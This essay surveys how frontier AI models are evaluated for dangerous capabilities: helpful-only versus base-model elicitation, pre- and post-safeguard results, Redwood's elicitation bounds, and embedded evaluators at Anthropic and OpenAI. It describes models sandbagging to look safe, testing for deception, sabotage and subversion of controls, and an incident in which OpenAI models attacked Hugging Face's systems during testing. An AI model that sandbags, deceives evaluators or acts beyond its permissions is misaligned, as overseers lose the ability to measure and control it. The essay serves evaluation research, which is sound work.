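Opponents reply that the chess program is a poor analogy for the abilities that matter most. Developers want models that are good at software engineering and at working alone on long tasks, so post-training strengthens those skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that the base version of GPT-4 performed poorly in METR's agent setup. Opponents accept that a post-trained model may refuse obviously harmful tasks, such as weapons work, or make little effort on them. But they expect a small amount of further training to fix this, and that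 is the purpose of a helpful-only model.

Evidence from tests of harmless skills mostly supports the reply. Wu and colleagues found that post-training improved Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics even when the prompts were plain text. Half of the models that İrsoy and colleagues tested got worse at short language tasks, but only slightly. Neither study tested skills that developers train a model to withhold.

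A helpful-only model is therefore the better main check, especially for work that takes many steps. The base model is still an easy extra check on factual knowledge if the tester uses a format that suits it. Some people who favour base-model tests also worry about creating a helpful-only model at all, because it will do whatever it is told. A company that makes one has to guard it closely for that reason.

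### Before and after safeguards

Companies have often published safety results for only one version of a model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards.

Suppose one model could answer 70% of dangerous questions correctly but complies with only 10% of requests, while another could answer 14% and complies with 50%. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, both models correctly answer 7% of requests with safeguards in place. But if an attacker got around the refusals, the first model would give five times as many correct answers as the second.

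Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on four models. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55% on chemistry) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) also complied with fewer than 15%.

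The researchers classed a model's knowledge as dangerous if it scored above 60% and its compliance as dangerous if it scored above 20%, thresholds they call arbitrary. Lowering the knowledge threshold to 50% would put Claude in the more knowledgeable group. Knowing the answer to a chemistry question also falls far short of being able to make a weapon. The researchers had to use mild questions because they had no access to the models without safeguards, and outsiders generally can't run the first half of the comparison unless companies help them.

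Company practice varied widely when Bowen and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and had given no results for the models with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want companies to say, at a minimum, whether a model passes a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to be able to test models without safeguards.

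### When a low score is reassuring

A low score is only reassuring if the model couldn't have scored much higher. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on what a model will do in a particular deployment.

Redwood describes four steps. A company worried that a model will plant security holes in its software would first choose a measure of harm, such as the number of holes per month. It would then build a test task similar to the real work, get the model to do as well as it can on it, and extrapolate from the result to the real deployment. A mistake at any step can make the estimated limit on harm too low. Getting the model to do its best can't help if the test task is much easier to monitor than the real work.

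Prompting a helpful-only model is enough if three conditions hold:

- The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
- Helpful-only training removes most of them.
- The remaining ones are unlikely.

An aversion to harmful tasks will probably show up throughout training, so training can remove it. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to look safe, is harder to remove because the model might do it only on the few tests that matter.

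Redwood judged that the models of the time couldn't sandbag so selectively. That would be a risky assumption about the much more capable models of late 2026. Without that assumption, the developer has to train the model on the dangerous task itself and show that this removes the underperformance. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split randomly into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set and the model was never trained on it.

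Outside evaluators can look for sandbagging too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident in the scores, though that added confidence depends on the answers being accurate.

### What the companies explain

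Critics of the safety reports companies published in 2025 said the results didn't support the conclusions. OpenAI gave o3 four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, but didn't say what score would have put them over it. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant.

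The critics also thought that companies weren't getting their models to perform as well as they could in tests. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from an older model, Sonnet 3.6, and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older one. Taken at face value, METR's better elicitation raised the score ten times as much as Anthropic's new model did. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may be true, but it didn't explain the difference. The critics chose this example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. Haste would explain Anthropic's low scores as well as a wish for them would.

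By 2026, companies were explaining more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment as eight claims and lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR (2026), which received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a staff member. METR also had ten business days to test the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier checkpoints.

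METR (2026) judged that what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey that the report relied on was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's internal suites of AI research tests.

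### Outsiders inside the companies

Testing a nearly finished model for ten days doesn't help if the danger arises earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught this, and that evaluators need the same access as employees.

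In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it said pooled or government funding would be better.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. Under its earlier terms, Anthropic could both require redactions and veto reports, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)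 say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing from their report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with a defined task for each of four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

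Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

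The nonprofit lab Transluce has the assignment most relevant to weak safety tests, because it will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, for which OpenAI pays only the running costs. Transluce's staff will see selected tests, many transcripts and at least one internal-only model. They can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce will tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

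Transluce says this isn't employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

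An assessor without a stake in the launch can notice a missing tool or ask for another run, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from its own weak elicitation. Readers benefit less, because they may get the assessor's verdict without the evidence.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August report allows a rare comparison between a company's internal and public accounts, because METR read both. The comparison concerns the pace of AI research rather than a benchmark result, but the incentive is similar. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects that pace and AI is a plausible cause.

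The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. That version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

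METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the real possibility that this guess was wrong about the threshold, which readers of a risk report needed to know.

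METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as a sign that the company had already crossed it.

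Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.
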